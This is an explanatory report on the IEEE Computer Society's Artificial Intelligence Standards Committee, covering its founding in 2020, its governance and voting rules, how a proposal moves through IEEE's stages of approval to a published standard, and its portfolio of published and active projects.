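# The IEEE Computer Society Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee: origins, structure and portfolio

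## How the committee was set up

The Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC) is the IEEE Computer Society body that sponsors technical standards for machine learning and artificial intelligence. As sponsor, it is responsible for each standard from the first proposal through maintenance after publication, while smaller groups under it write the text. The committee has existed since December 2020 and first met on 22 February 2021. IEEE already had AI projects under way in several places by then, and the committee spent much of its first meeting deciding which of them it should take over.

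### The layers above and below

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association and public charity. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), runs standards development for the whole organisation and publishes the finished standards. The IEEE SA Standards Board authorises every new project and gives final approval to every standard.

The subject expertise comes from IEEE's technical societies, including the Computer Society. The society's Standards Activities Board (SAB) oversees its standards committees and appoints their chairs. The society counts seventeen such committees on a page with the board's 2024 membership, in fields as different as local area networks and online gaming.

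A standards committee therefore answers to two boards. Its chair comes from the SAB, but its rules, its project requests and its finished drafts all go to the Standards Board. The founding rules, IEEE's *Policies and Procedures for Standards Development for the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* (2020), include an order of precedence in case the two disagree: the Standards Board's bylaws, manual and resolutions all rank above the SAB's procedures. (New York State's law on not-for-profit corporations ranks above everything IEEE has written.)

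Under the same rules, a standards committee is responsible for developing and coordinating a project and for maintaining the standard once the Standards Board has approved it. Older IEEE documents call such a committee a "sponsor". The Standards Board allowed committees to use the newer term in their rules in June 2019, according to resolutions published by IEEE SA. Working groups, one level below the committee, do the drafting. Each is responsible for the content of one or more documents and must respond to objections to them. IEEE's codes follow this structure. In C/AISC, C stands for the Computer Society and AISC for the committee.

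Projects also have codes, which start with a P until the Standards Board approves the finished document. In the list of decisions IEEE SA (2020) published for 3 December 2020, for instance, a new project on face recognition appears as P2945 and a finished standard for industrial fibre lasers as IEEE 2065. Revision projects also have the P, so P1450 in the same list is a project to revise the existing IEEE 1450.

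IEEE publishes three types of document that people call standards. A standard in the narrow sense contains mandatory requirements that anyone claiming to conform to it must meet. A recommended practice sets out the procedures that IEEE prefers. A guide describes alternative approaches without firmly recommending one. A Standards Board resolution of December 2020 on drafting covers all three types, and its phrase "technical necessities, preferences, and options" matches them fairly well. The type matters when reading the committee's project list, because a good part of its early work consisted of guides and recommended practices, and strictly speaking nobody can fail to comply with those. All three types are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

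### Where AI projects sat before

Until December 2020, the Computer Society had no committee for AI, and its AI projects were spread across at least five committees with other purposes.

The oddest placement was in the Learning Technology Standards Committee, which covers educational technology. IEEE's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee Meeting Draft Minutes* (2021) lists seven of that committee's projects among the agenda items. Four concern education, but the other three have no obvious connection with it: P3652.1, a guide to federated machine learning, in which several organisations train one shared model without pooling their raw data; P2894, a guide to explainable AI, or methods that let people see why a system produced a given output; and P2961, a guide to collaborative edge computing.

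The SAB also runs its own standards committee for projects that fit no existing committee. The Standards Board authorised the face recognition project P2945 under this committee on 3 December 2020, the same day it accepted the AI committee's rules. That day it also authorised P2975, on data attributes for industrial AI, under the Smart Manufacturing committee.

P7003, a project on bias in algorithms, belonged to the Software and Systems Engineering Standards Committee, and P2941, on how to represent neural networks, belonged to the Data Compression committee. The minutes of a meeting on 9 December 2020 (IEEE, 2020) record that the P2941 group agreed to take on a proposal for representing and compressing convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition.

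Other IEEE societies also had AI projects and continued to start new ones. In February 2021, about two weeks before the new committee's first meeting, the Standards Board authorised P2976, a standard for explainable AI, under the Computational Intelligence Society (IEEE SA, 2021). IEEE then had explainable-AI projects in two societies. The new committee could organise the Computer Society's AI projects but had no authority over those of other societies.

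### From proposal to recognition

The earliest public trace of the committee is in the records of the P7003 working group. The minutes for 1 October 2020 record an announcement that the Computer Society "has proposed setting up an AI Standards Committee", with a note that P7003 itself came under software engineering (IEEE, 2020). The agenda, posted in September, lists the same item, so the proposal dates from September at the latest (IEEE, 2020). Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham, who led the P7003 group, became the new committee's first chair, which may explain why the news appears in the group's records.

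The committee's rules reached IEEE SA on 28 November, and the Standards Board accepted them on 3 December. Five days looks quick for a document of more than twenty pages, but most of it is a template. IEEE SA supplies standard wording for such rules, and the committee filled in the 2017 version, which the Standards Board still allowed for anything that arrived before March 2021. There is a small muddle in the records about who did the accepting. In the draft minutes of the first meeting the credit goes to AudCom, the Standards Board's audit committee. AudCom only reviews a committee's rules and recommends them, though, and on the title page of the rules the acceptance is the Standards Board's. (AudCom recommended a newer set of rules for the committee in June 2025, as minutes from IEEE SA (2025) show.)

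In a one-sentence resolution separate from the acceptance of the rules, also in December 2020, the Standards Board formally created the committee by recognising C/AISC "as an official Standards Committee" under clause 5.2.2 of its bylaws. The board used the same stock wording that month for five other committees, two of them from the Computer Society, on functional safety and online gaming. In September 2019 it had recognised three more from the same society, for blockchain, data compression and smart manufacturing. The AI committee was therefore one of six that the Computer Society gained in about fifteen months.

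The order of events was also ordinary. At its March 2020 meeting, AudCom twice recommended a new committee's rules and then moved directly to a motion to recognise that committee, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE-SA Standards Board Audit Committee (AudCom) Meeting Minutes* (2020). By contrast, when the Computer Society set up a committee for voting systems in 2013, AudCom recommended recognition before the rules were ready and left the work under the SAB in the meantime, according to IEEE SA's *AudCom Minutes 21 August 2013* (2013). The AI committee needed no interim arrangement because its rules and its recognition came in the same month.

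The public record does not give the Computer Society's reasons for founding the committee. The closest evidence is another announcement to the P7003 group, on 7 January 2021. According to the minutes (IEEE, 2021), the society now had an AI committee, and some working groups might move there if they were not "previously on an appropriate committee". P7003 would stay where it was. This suggests that the society wanted to bring stray projects under a suitable committee, which is plausible given how scattered the projects described above were. The evidence is weak, though, because it is one line of news to a group that the change did not affect.

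On 28 January 2021, the IEEE Computer Society (2021) published an open invitation to a one-hour online kick-off meeting. Anyone with an IEEE SA account could register interest in the committee, choose to follow or take part in its work, and declare an affiliation. The contacts were Koene, the chair, and Christy Bahn, the IEEE SA programme manager, who had also been the staff member at the P7003 meetings.

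### The first meeting

More than 90 people appear on the attendance list for the committee's first meeting, on 22 February 2021. They came from companies including Intel, Nvidia, Huawei, China Telecom and Lockheed Martin, from a British government department, and from universities in Chile, Sri Lanka, South Africa, Poland and many other countries. All of them counted as voting members under a rule that applies only to a committee's first meeting.

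Koene chaired the meeting and announced Richard Tong of Squirrel AI Learning, an education technology company, as vice-chair. The post of secretary stayed empty. The committee approved two sets of rules for working groups, one for groups in which individuals vote and one for groups in which organisations vote. It then dealt with eight of the projects. The meeting lasted 67 minutes.

| Project | Subject | Type | Decision |
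|---|---|---|---|
| P2986 | Privacy and security for federated machine learning | Recommended practice | Submission to the Standards Board's reviewers |
| P2894 | Explainable AI | Guide | Transfer from Learning Technology |
| P3652.1 | Federated machine learning | Guide | Transfer from Learning Technology |
| P2961 | Collaborative edge computing | Guide | Transfer from Learning Technology, by majority vote |
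| P7004 | Child and student data governance | Standard | Joint responsibility |
| P7004.1 | Security, privacy and data governance in virtual classrooms | Recommended practice | Joint responsibility |
| P2247.3 | Evaluation of adaptive instructional systems | Recommended practice | Joint responsibility |
| P2247.4 | Ethically aligned design of AI in adaptive instructional systems | Recommended practice | Joint responsibility |

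The committee voted without objection to send P2986, the only new proposal, to NesCom, which reviews project requests for the Standards Board. The Standards Board had already authorised the other seven, and the only question was who should look after them.

Under joint responsibility, a project stays with its existing committee and a second committee shares the oversight. The four projects in this group came up under a heading about ethical and safe AI. All four concern teaching, including what schools and companies may do with pupils' data and how to evaluate software that adapts its lessons to the learner. The three projects that moved outright concern techniques that anyone might use. This division seems sensible, although the minutes give no reason why some projects moved and others did not.

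The meeting deferred two matters to the next one, on 26 April: the projects in the SAB's own standards committee, and coordination with other standards committees, for which time ran out. The second omission was more awkward because many committees already had AI work of their own.

These minutes are a draft and should be read with care. They list the result of the vote on P2894 under P2984, which is surely a typo, and omit the count for the one contested vote.

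### What the scope takes in and leaves open

The contested vote was about edge computing, and the disagreement was over the committee's scope. Under its rules, the committee is responsible for standards that "enable the governance and practice of artificial intelligence" as they relate to "computational approaches to machine learning, algorithms and related data usage".

"Governance and practice" is broad. It covers documents on how an organisation should manage and account for an AI system, as well as documents on how engineers should build or test one. The second phrase seems to narrow the field to machine learning and its data, but it also includes "algorithms" without qualification, and nearly all software consists of algorithms. The scope doesn't mention the hardware and networks on which AI runs, products in which AI is only one component, or what should happen when a project fits another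 committee's field equally well.

P2961 fell into the first of these gaps. Edge computing means processing data on or near the devices that produce it, such as cameras or phones, rather than in a distant data centre. Many AI systems work this way to save time and keep data local, but so do systems without AI, and edge computing could reasonably be seen as a matter of network architecture that belongs elsewhere. Participants discussed how the term related to AI and to the committee's scope. Tong moved that the committee take the project, and the members voted through the meeting software. The draft says that the motion carried by a majority, but it doesn't show the margin because the vote counts are placeholders ("XX Approve – XX Disapprove").

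The vote set no formal precedent. An ordinary majority was enough to decide that a doubtful project fell within the committee's scope, although changing the scope's wording requires a two-thirds vote and notice to the Standards Board.

On 9 November 2021 the Standards Board authorised four new projects under the committee (IEEE SA, 2021): one on terminology and data formats, one on evaluating dialogue systems, one on testing the robustness of image recognition, and a guide to federated learning that uses blockchain. The last could have gone to the Computer Society's blockchain committee, which was two years old by then. The scope statement on IEEE's page for the committee is still the one from 2020, apart from one added comma.

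## Officers, members and working groups

The chair has more power over the committee than anyone else in it. Under the IEEE Computer Society's *Policies & Procedures Manual and Operations Handbooks*, the society's vice president for standards activities, who also chairs the SAB, chooses the chair. Some standards committees elect their own chairs, and the vice president only approves the result, but the AI committee's 2020 rules don't provide for an election. Darren Galpin is vice president in 2026, according to Galpin's *IEEE Computer Society Standards Activity Newsletter* (2026).

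### The officers

Under IEEE's 2020 rules for the committee, the chair appoints a vice-chair, a secretary and a treasurer. Officers serve for one year but may stay until a successor takes over, and the rules set no limit on the number of terms. The rules mark the treasurer's duties "Not Applicable", yet they also say the treasurer should help decide who may skip a meeting fee.

The chair also appoints the first chair of every new working group. In meetings, the chair puts motions to a vote but may not propose them. To give a technical opinion, the chair can hand over to the vice-chair.

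Members can remove an officer by a two-thirds vote in a closed session, after hearing the officer's rebuttal. If the officer is the chair, the SAB must affirm the removal. The SAB can also remove a chair by its own vote if the chair's election broke the committee's rules, or if the SAB's vice-chair for "vitality", who watches for inactive committees, recommends the removal. The chair must receive at least 14 days' notice and has a right of reply. The SAB is made up largely of the chairs of the society's standards committees, all of whom have votes.

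Richard Tong, the first vice-chair, succeeded Ansgar Koene as chair between February 2021 and 2025. *Shaping the Future of AI Standardization*, IEEE's 2025 announcement of a conference keynote, describes Tong as chair. The IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* page lists Tong as chair, Jeanine DeFalco as vice-chair and Randy Soper as secretary. There is no treasurer. The page also names Christy Bahn, who is still IEEE SA's programme manager for the committee but is not an officer.

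Tong is also the liaison between the Computer Society and SC 42, the AI committee that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC run together. Tong used to chair the Learning Technology committee, where several of the AI committee's first projects began, and now chairs the working group for P3394, a standard interface for agents built on large language models. P3394 is one of the AI committee's projects, so the committee's chair also leads a group that the committee oversees. The 2020 rules on officers don't forbid this, and the vice-chair can take over when the chair steps aside.

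### How members get a vote

Officers must belong to IEEE or one of its societies, and to IEEE SA. Ordinary participants need neither membership. A person becomes a non-voting member of the committee by attending one meeting and a voting member by attending two of the last four. Voting rights begin at the end of the second meeting, and keeping them requires the same attendance. Online attendance counts only if the person stays for at least half the scheduled time and pays any meeting fee. The chair may let a member who doesn't meet the attendance requirement keep the vote, for reasons such as illness or an outstanding contribution.

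The first meeting was an exception. The rules gave a vote to those present "upon request", but according to IEEE's draft minutes, attendees received one unless they contacted Bahn to decline it. Some of the 93 people who became voting members that day had probably come only to find out what the committee was.

Officers, working group chairs and the committee's liaison representatives can vote regardless of attendance. The number of these automatic votes therefore tends to grow with the number of working groups. The committee's chair picks each group's first chair, and so influences who votes on the committee. A working group chair who cannot attend may send another officer of the group as a proxy.

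People without a vote can still follow much of the committee's work. According to IEEE SA's *How to Participate*, anyone who registers and declares an affiliation receives instructions for joining a public mailing list. The committee's IEEE SA home page lists the document store as being for voting members only.

### How many make a quorum

A meeting can make binding decisions only if a quorum of voting members is present. The rules set the quorum at a majority when there are fewer than 50 voting members, and at 10% of the voting members or 26 people, whichever is greater, when there are 50 or more.

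A committee with 40 voting members therefore needs 21 of them for a quorum, and one with 49 needs 25. From 50 members upward the second rule applies, and the quorum is 26 until the voting membership passes 260, when 10% becomes the larger figure. With 300 voting members, the quorum is 30.

In 2021 the committee had 93 voting members and a quorum of 26, or 28%. Abstentions don't count as votes. If 26 members attend a meeting and all of them vote, 14 (15% of the membership) can approve a project request or send a draft to ballot. Eighteen can adopt new rules for the committee, although those take effect only once the Standards Board accepts them. Email votes are harder to pass because more than half of all voting members must respond. With 93 members, that means at least 47 responses and, if nobody abstains, at least 24 approvals.

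A meeting without a quorum may still act, but its decisions must be confirmed by a letter or electronic ballot. A low quorum makes sense for a large committee of volunteers in many time zones, which might otherwise rarely be able to decide anything. It also allows a fairly small group of regular attenders to decide ordinary business.

### Individuals or organisations

IEEE working groups use either the individual method, in which each person has a vote, or the entity method, in which an organisation joins the group, sends a representative and has one vote. Simpson, a system architect at General Electric who chaired IEEE SA's Corporate Advisory Group, says that IEEE SA created the entity method because industry wanted it, and that whoever submits the project request chooses the method.

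The committee runs both individual and entity projects. Galpin's newsletter for May 2026 lists two of its project requests: P3123, an individual project on the terminology of AI and machine learning, and P3488, an entity project on labelling images of electricity lines with AI.

*NEETRAC Examines Implications of IEEE Entity Standards for North American Utilities* (T&D World, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the two methods and is the source of the minimum numbers below. NEETRAC, which wrote the article, is a consortium of 33 North American electric utilities and equipment makers based at Georgia Tech, and is a critic of the second method.

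| | Individual method | Entity method |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Each person | Each organisation, once |
| Basis for the vote | The person's own qualifications and experience | The organisation's interests, and its instructions if it gives any |
| Who can join a working group | Any interested person | Organisations with paid IEEE SA membership |
| Annual membership fee | None for working group participation | $4,200 to $16,000 |
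| Minimum to form a working group | 10 people | 3 organisations |
| Minimum to vote on a finished standard | 10 people | 5 organisations |

According to IEEE SA, entity membership is open to companies, government agencies, universities, trade associations, user groups, non-profit bodies and others. On IEEE SA's price list, companies with annual revenue under $5 million and all universities, non-profits and government agencies pay the lowest fee, while companies with revenue above $500 million pay the highest. Members in both groups have one vote each. A working group may also charge its own fee.

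IEEE SA's *The Entity Standards Development Process FAQs* explains that the charge pays for project management and administration. It also states that a member organisation may hire a consultant to represent it, provided the consultant discloses this to the group. An organisation that hasn't joined can attend one working group meeting to decide whether to join, according to an IEEE SA handout (2021), and a group can vote to invite an outside expert to up to three meetings.

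The same division applies to the final vote on a standard. Under the *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual*, individual members vote on individual ballots and entity members vote on entity ballots.

A company might prefer the entity method because it can tell its representative how to vote and needs only two partners to start a working group. A rival with ten engineers in the room also has only one vote, whereas in an individual group those engineers would have ten. They should vote on their own professional judgement, but a competitor may not want to rely on that. A company that wants advice from academics and independent specialists has reason to choose the individual method, because those people can take part without an employer who pays. The fee hardly matters to a firm with half a billion dollars in revenue, but $4,200 a year could easily decide the choice for a small charity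 that wants a say in one standard.

### Subcommittees with delegated powers

Under the 2020 rules, the full committee handled every project request and every decision to send a draft to ballot. The clause for setting up a "responsible subcommittee", a subgroup that can take such decisions on a committee's behalf, reads "Not Applicable". The rules still defined the term and listed the duties of the subcommittee's chair, but that list is presumably left over from the template.

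The committee now has two subcommittees, listed in the site menu on IEEE SA's *Events* page for the committee as the "AISC Responsible Subcommittee" and the "GENAI Subcommittee". The GENAI Subcommittee coordinates standards for large models. Its remit, described on IEEE SA's *Generative AI and Foundation Model Subcommittee* page, covers language, image, video and multimodal models, their security and data requirements, and versions for industries such as finance, medicine and electric power.

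The page reproduces a clause with five powers that the committee may delegate to a responsible subcommittee:

- forming, changing and disbanding working groups
- approving project requests
- submitting those requests to the Standards Board, along with later requests to extend, modify or withdraw a project
- sending drafts to ballot
- changing a project's scope, with a matching change to the project request

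The page lists no exceptions, so the generative AI subcommittee probably has all five powers. The full committee remains responsible for oversight.

This clause is numbered 5.1.4, a number that doesn't exist in the 2020 rules, so it presumably comes from the version that AudCom recommended for acceptance on 17 June 2025. That recommendation may have been mostly a routine renewal, since committees must renew their rules every five years and the AI committee's rules dated from December 2020. IEEE SA's minutes record one recusal and no discussion.

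Then, on 8 September, AudCom recommended that the Standards Board "deem without issue" the committee's "Common" working group rules, according to draft minutes from IEEE SA (2025). In IEEE SA's *Policies and Procedures for Standards Development*, the template for such rules, "Common" means one text for the committee's working groups in general, which the committee can require them to use or offer as an option.

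The generative AI subcommittee's chair, Amy Jiang, and its secretary, Jianong Li, are from Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute. The vice-chair, Boon Chong Ang, is from Intel. The chair appoints the subcommittee's members, whereas the full committee gives votes to people who attend.

### Who takes part, and who doesn't

An undated public list from IEEE SA names about 80 members of the committee. About a third of the people at the first meeting are on it, and Koene is not. Many members come from universities in countries from Colombia to Japan. Members' company affiliations include Alibaba, Huawei, Lenovo, Nvidia, Lockheed Martin and Tata Consultancy Services. Fourteen people give their affiliation as "Self".

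No one on this list or the subcommittee's list gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon as an affiliation, which is a striking gap for a committee that writes standards for large language models. Those companies may still take part, since an employee could be among the fourteen or could work in a working group without joining the committee.

No single organisation dominates the committee's list. Alibaba has the most members, with three. Seventeen members, about a fifth, are from companies, universities and institutes in mainland China. The share is higher on the generative AI subcommittee, where eight of the 20 members are from Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba, Lenovo, SenseTime and Haier. The list spells Lenovo "Levono" in one place, so it may contain other errors. The simplest explanation for the higher share is that Chinese companies and institutes have joined and most of the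 large American developers have not.

This might matter because, according to NEETRAC's article, Chinese state-owned companies and universities have used the entity method to turn their own electric power practices into IEEE standards. One of its examples is a 2019 guide to designing overhead power lines, which was based on the strongest wind expected in 50 years, although the North American safety code requires 100. A subcommittee of IEEE's own power engineers submitted 194 objections. On another standard, for power line fittings, NEETRAC's members and the same subcommittee submitted 79 comments. Other voters submitted only one comment in total, which suggests that few other people had read the draft closely.

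NEETRAC is an interested party, and it concedes that most of IEEE's earlier standards in this field were "highly North American-centric". So part of the complaint is that North America is losing an advantage. The article is about electric power rather than AI, although this committee's P3488 covers both.

NEETRAC says that the technical committees above the working groups check procedure and not content. The AI committee's rules also limit its approval of a draft before ballot to "conducting a procedural review". If a few companies controlled a working group, neither the group nor its critics could count on the committee to correct the group's technical choices.

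The rules do contain safeguards. Meetings are open to anyone with a material interest, except for closed sessions on matters such as personnel or legal advice, and meeting fees must not be used to keep people out. Entity groups are less open, because an organisation has to pay after its first visit. Participants also declare their affiliations, which lets others see when several people come from one company, though they learn little from a declaration of "Self". The strongest safeguard is that no single interest category may dominate the ballot on the finished draft. The rules are weaker for drafting, where the process "should strive" for balance.

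How well this works depends mostly on who drafts the standards. Each working group must keep a roster, but the public membership lists cover only the committee and its generative AI subcommittee, and don't show who belongs to which working group.

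## How a proposal becomes a published standard

A proposal needs five approvals to become an IEEE standard. The AI committee votes on the project request, and the Standards Board then votes on whether to authorise the project. Once a draft is ready, the committee votes on whether to release it. A group formed for that draft then votes in the Standards Association ballot, the only vote of the five that concerns the draft's technical content. The Standards Board takes the final vote.

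### From proposal to authorised project

IEEE's 2020 rules for the committee allow, but do not require, a new proposal to go first to a study group or an existing working group. Everyone who attends a study group can vote, unless the project uses the entity method, in which case the attending organisations vote instead. A simple majority of those voting decides. If the group favours the project, it sends the committee a report and a draft Project Authorization Request (PAR), the form that states the proposed standard's title, scope and purpose. The newer rules that AudCom recommended in 2025 may differ in detail.

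The report should cover four criteria:

- whether the market is likely to accept the standard, and whether it is technically feasible
- how it relates to existing standards, and whether it is distinct from other projects
- whether enough volunteers will lead the project and take part
- whether its scope and objectives are realistic

The committee "should" consider these criteria. In IEEE's vocabulary, "should" marks a recommendation, so a project can fail a criterion and still go ahead. The committee probably isn't strict about distinctness. Its project list, the IEEE Computer Society's *Active PARs*, includes both P3419, on evaluating large language models, and P3426, on measuring the capabilities of foundation models. The committee had already published IEEE 3378, on evaluating large deep learning models, in 2025.

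The committee, or a subcommittee with delegated powers, decides by a majority of votes cast whether to send the PAR to the Standards Board. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* sets the deadline for submission at six months after the first decision to start the project. A study group or working group that has met for six months without submitting a PAR must stop its formal work unless the committee grants it one six-month extension.

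NesCom then checks that the PAR contains all the necessary information and recommends approval or disapproval. The Standards Board can authorise a project by a majority of the voting members present, according to IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*. Projects often get no separate vote, because under the operations manual NesCom's recommendations go on a "consent agenda", which the board adopts as a whole unless a member asks to remove an item. The board meets quarterly and can also decide electronically between meetings.

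An authorised project has four years to finish. After that, the committee must request an extension of one or more years, or the project may be administratively withdrawn. Extensions are common. IEEE SA's *22 Oct 2025 NesCom recommendations v1* (2025) includes several, for projects as different as power-line grounding and the verification of autonomous systems. One of the AI committee's projects, P7015 on data and AI literacy, was recommended for an extension to the end of 2026, according to minutes from IEEE SA (2025), and became a standard that year.

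### Drafting and patents

Every draft that the working group writes must carry a notice that it is unapproved and that nobody may use it to claim compliance.

Once the board has authorised the project, the chair must ask at every meeting whether anyone knows of a patent claim that might be essential to the standard. The *Standards Board Bylaws* define a claim as essential if it was necessary to implement part of the standard because there was no commercially and technically feasible alternative when the board approved the standard. If someone identifies such a claim, IEEE asks the patent holder for a "letter of assurance". The holder can use the letter to promise not to enforce the patent against people who implement the standard, or to offer everyone a licence, either free or at a reasonable rate. If the holder refuses, the matter goes to the Standards Board's patent committee.

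Participants must report any potentially essential patents that they know they or their employers hold. Neither participants nor IEEE have to search for such patents, and IEEE doesn't judge whether a patent is valid or a licence fee is reasonable. A company that implements a published standard could therefore receive a demand from the holder of a patent that nobody had reported.

When the working group considers the draft ready, the committee or a subcommittee decides by majority whether to release it to ballot.

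### Forming the ballot group

The working group's chair invites everyone who has registered an interest in the project to join the ballot group, and IEEE SA advertises the invitation on its website. The invitation stays open for at least 15 days. IEEE SA members can join, and non-members can join by paying a fee for that ballot. The group's membership is fixed once voting begins. On the committee's project list, P3394, the interface for language model agents, is at the invitation stage.

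No interest category may make up more than a third of the group. The usual categories are producers, users and people with a general interest, and the working group can add others, such as academics. With only three categories, each would need exactly a third of the members, so in practice most groups need at least four.

Individuals choose their own category, and colleagues from one company may choose different ones, so the balance rule alone wouldn't stop a company from filling a ballot group with its staff. A separate rule prohibits dominance by any organisation. If the committee suspects dominance, it must tell the Standards Board. The default remedy is to combine the votes of everyone affiliated with that organisation into one.

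### The vote, with an invented example

The first ballot lasts at least 30 days. Members can approve the draft, reject it or abstain. A rejection counts in the approval rate only if it comes with a comment, which should explain what change would lead the voter to approve the draft.

The following example is invented. Sixty people join the ballot group for a standard on testing chatbots: 18 producers, 16 users, 14 academics and 12 people with a general interest. The largest category has 30% of the members, so the group is balanced. Forty-eight people vote. The draft narrowly fails, the working group revises it, and three objectors change their votes in a second round.

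| | First ballot | Second round | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots returned | 48 of 60 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | At least 75% |
| Abstentions | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | Below 30% |
| Approve | 30 | 33 | |
| Reject, with comment | 11 | 8 | |
| Reject, without comment | 1 | 1 | Left out of the approval rate |
| Approval rate | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 33 of 41 (80.5%) | At least 75% |

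If fewer than 45 people had voted by the closing date, the working group could have kept the first ballot open for up to 60 more days. If the return rate is still below 75% after an extension, the ballot fails and the committee decides what to do with the draft.

The thresholds don't require approval from a majority of the whole group. In a group of 60 members, if 45 returned ballots, including 13 abstentions and eight rejections with comments, the remaining 24 approvals would be enough, although they represent only 40% of the group.

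A public review starts on the same day as the first ballot and lasts 60 days. Anyone can buy the draft and send in comments. The working group must consider and answer them, but public commenters have no vote.

### Answering objections

The working group, or part of it, handles the comments, so the people who wrote the draft also judge the objections to it. They must record whether they accepted, revised or rejected each proposed change, and give a reason unless they adopted it word for word. They must make "a reasonable attempt" to resolve every vote against the draft that came with a comment, but they don't have to make the change the voter wants.

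The draft then goes back to the same voters in a "recirculation" of at least ten days. They see all substantive changes since the last ballot and each unresolved objection, with the objector's name and the working group's reply. They can then change their votes. Once a draft has 75% approval, new comments may concern only the changed text, other text that the changes affect, or the subject of an unresolved objection. If someone votes against the draft with a new comment within these limits, the working group must work to resolve it, which can mean another recirculation.

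The working group can also rule comments out of scope. If it rules out all of an objector's comments and explains why, it may treat the vote as a rejection without comment, which no longer affects the approval rate. In the invented first ballot, reclassifying one objector's vote would have changed the result from 30 of 41 to 30 of 40, or 75%, which is enough to pass. However, until a draft reaches 75%, the group can rule out only comments that aren't based on the draft. It must also explain any reclassified vote to RevCom, the Standards Board's committee for finished drafts.

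RevCom checks that the title fits the scope in the PAR, that the ballot group was balanced and that every comment received a response. It also receives all unresolved objections, and objectors may present their views at its meeting. It then makes a recommendation to the Standards Board. Final approval requires the support of at least 75% of the board members present, compared with a simple majority to authorise the project.

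### After publication

IEEE's editors prepare the approved text for publication. The operations manual says the committee should start revising a standard when any of its material becomes obsolete or incorrect. A revision reopens the whole document and goes through the same steps as a new standard, while an amendment changes only part of the document. To withdraw a standard early, the committee needs another ballot, with a 50% return and 75% approval.

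An unrevised standard stays active for about ten years. At the start of the calendar year after its tenth anniversary, the Standards Board considers moving it to inactive status, which means IEEE keeps it only for historical reference. IEEE 3378, from 2025, could therefore stay active unchanged until early 2036, a long time for a document on evaluating large AI models.

Working groups in a fast-moving field can give a standard a shorter life by publishing it as a "trial-use" document, which expires after three years. Users can send comments in the meantime. The committee's P3354, on reconstructing three-dimensional objects from photographs, is a trial-use project.

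### What sponsorship certifies

According to IEEE SA, approval means that IEEE believes a document is "consistent with good engineering practice" and represents a consensus. The evidence that the engineering is sound comes from the working group and the ballot. Before the ballot, the committee reviews only procedure. Afterwards, RevCom and the Standards Board check that the process was correct and that the working group considered the objections. The committee's sponsorship therefore shows that a draft followed the proper steps, but it is little evidence of whether the committee's own members think the draft is good.

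Appeals follow the same division. People who disagree with a technical decision can object in the working group or comment during the ballot, but they can't appeal it. For example, someone who thinks a standard uses the wrong measure of fairness can't appeal on that basis, but can appeal if they made the point in a ballot comment and never received a reply.

A procedural complaint goes first to the working group and then to the committee. If that doesn't settle it, the person can file a written appeal with the committee's chair within 30 days of the event. At least five uninvolved members have 45 days to decide whether to recommend a hearing. A panel of three hears the case, and the person appealing must show both the harm and the improper action. The panel must give a written decision within 30 days. The person then has 30 days to appeal to the Standards Board. Unless there is significant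 new evidence, the board considers only whether the committee's panel followed its own procedures. The final appeal is to IEEE SA's Board of Governors.

Approval of a standard doesn't certify any product. A company that puts the number of an IEEE standard on its software without authorisation is making its own declaration of conformance, and must say that IEEE hasn't certified or endorsed the product. IEEE doesn't offer interpretations of its standards, so it won't settle arguments about what they mean. Using a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

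### How long it takes

The committee dealt with both P2986 and P2961 at its first meeting, in February 2021, and their histories since then have been very different.

P2986, a new proposal on privacy and security in federated machine learning, missed the Standards Board's February 2021 approvals by about two weeks and needed a later decision. IEEE SA now lists it among the committee's published standards, dated 2023, so publication came between 22 and 34 months after the committee's vote.

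P2961, the guide to collaborative edge computing, predates the committee. The Standards Board authorised it on 24 September 2020, according to IEEE SA's project page, but it did not reach RevCom's agenda until 21 October 2026, more than six years later. Its original four-year authorisation ended in 2024, so the board has presumably extended it at least once.

The committee's lists don't show what RevCom or the board decided. P2961 is still listed as an active project, not as a published standard. This doesn't mean it failed, because two projects from RevCom's September agenda, P3398 and P3462, are also still listed as active.

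No reason for the delay appears in the records either. Nothing connects it with the earlier dispute over whether edge computing belonged in the committee, though that dispute is an obvious possible cause. P2986 may have been easier to write because IEEE already had a 2020 guide to federated learning to build on.

P3123, on AI terminology, has probably had to start again. Galpin's newsletter for May 2026 lists it as a new PAR, but the Standards Board had already authorised a project on AI terminology and data formats in November 2021. That project's four years would have ended in late 2025. Its number also fits the earlier date, since the other three projects that the board authorised for the committee that day became IEEE 3127, 3128 and 3129, while many of the new projects in the newsletter have numbers above 4100. The newsletter doesn't mention an earlier PAR, so the committee could have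 withdrawn the first one rather than let it lapse. The new title leaves out data formats.

If P3123 is the 2021 project, the four projects from that day give a rough idea of how quickly the committee works. IEEE 3129, on testing the robustness of image recognition, was finished in 2023. The standards on dialogue systems and blockchain-based federated learning took until 2025, close to the four-year limit, and the terminology project is back at the drafting stage.

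## What the committee has published and what it is drafting

In October 2026, IEEE SA listed 28 published documents from the committee. The list omits at least one, IEEE 3482, on modelling digital humans, which the Standards Board approved in May or June 2026 according to IEEE SA, bringing the total to at least 29. Of these 29, one dates from 2020, one from 2021, two from 2022, five from 2023, four from 2024, nine from 2025 and seven from 2026.

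Eighteen of the 29 documents are standards in the narrow sense, ten are guides or recommended practices, and one, IEEE 2841, has no type in its listed title. The ten include IEEE 3348, on digital clothes. The committee lists it as a standard, but IEEE SA says the Standards Board approved it as a recommended practice.

The list of unfinished work is much longer. In October 2026 the IEEE Computer Society's page for the committee listed 73 active projects, 48 entity and 25 individual. Working groups were still drafting 54 of them, 12 were at some stage of the ballot, and seven had reached a RevCom agenda.

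New projects are also arriving faster than the committee finishes old ones. Between 10 September 2025 and 17 September 2026, the Standards Board authorised 24 projects for the committee and approved nine of its documents. One project, P3375 on chips for computer vision, was withdrawn. The board authorised eight of the 24 on the first day of that period, according to IEEE SA's notice, and their subjects include reinforcement learning systems, robots for elderly care and AI platforms for the poultry industry. At nine documents a year, the committee would need about eight years to finish its present projects, even if it started no new ones. Unless it works faster, many of them will outlast their four-year authorisations.

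### The early infrastructure documents

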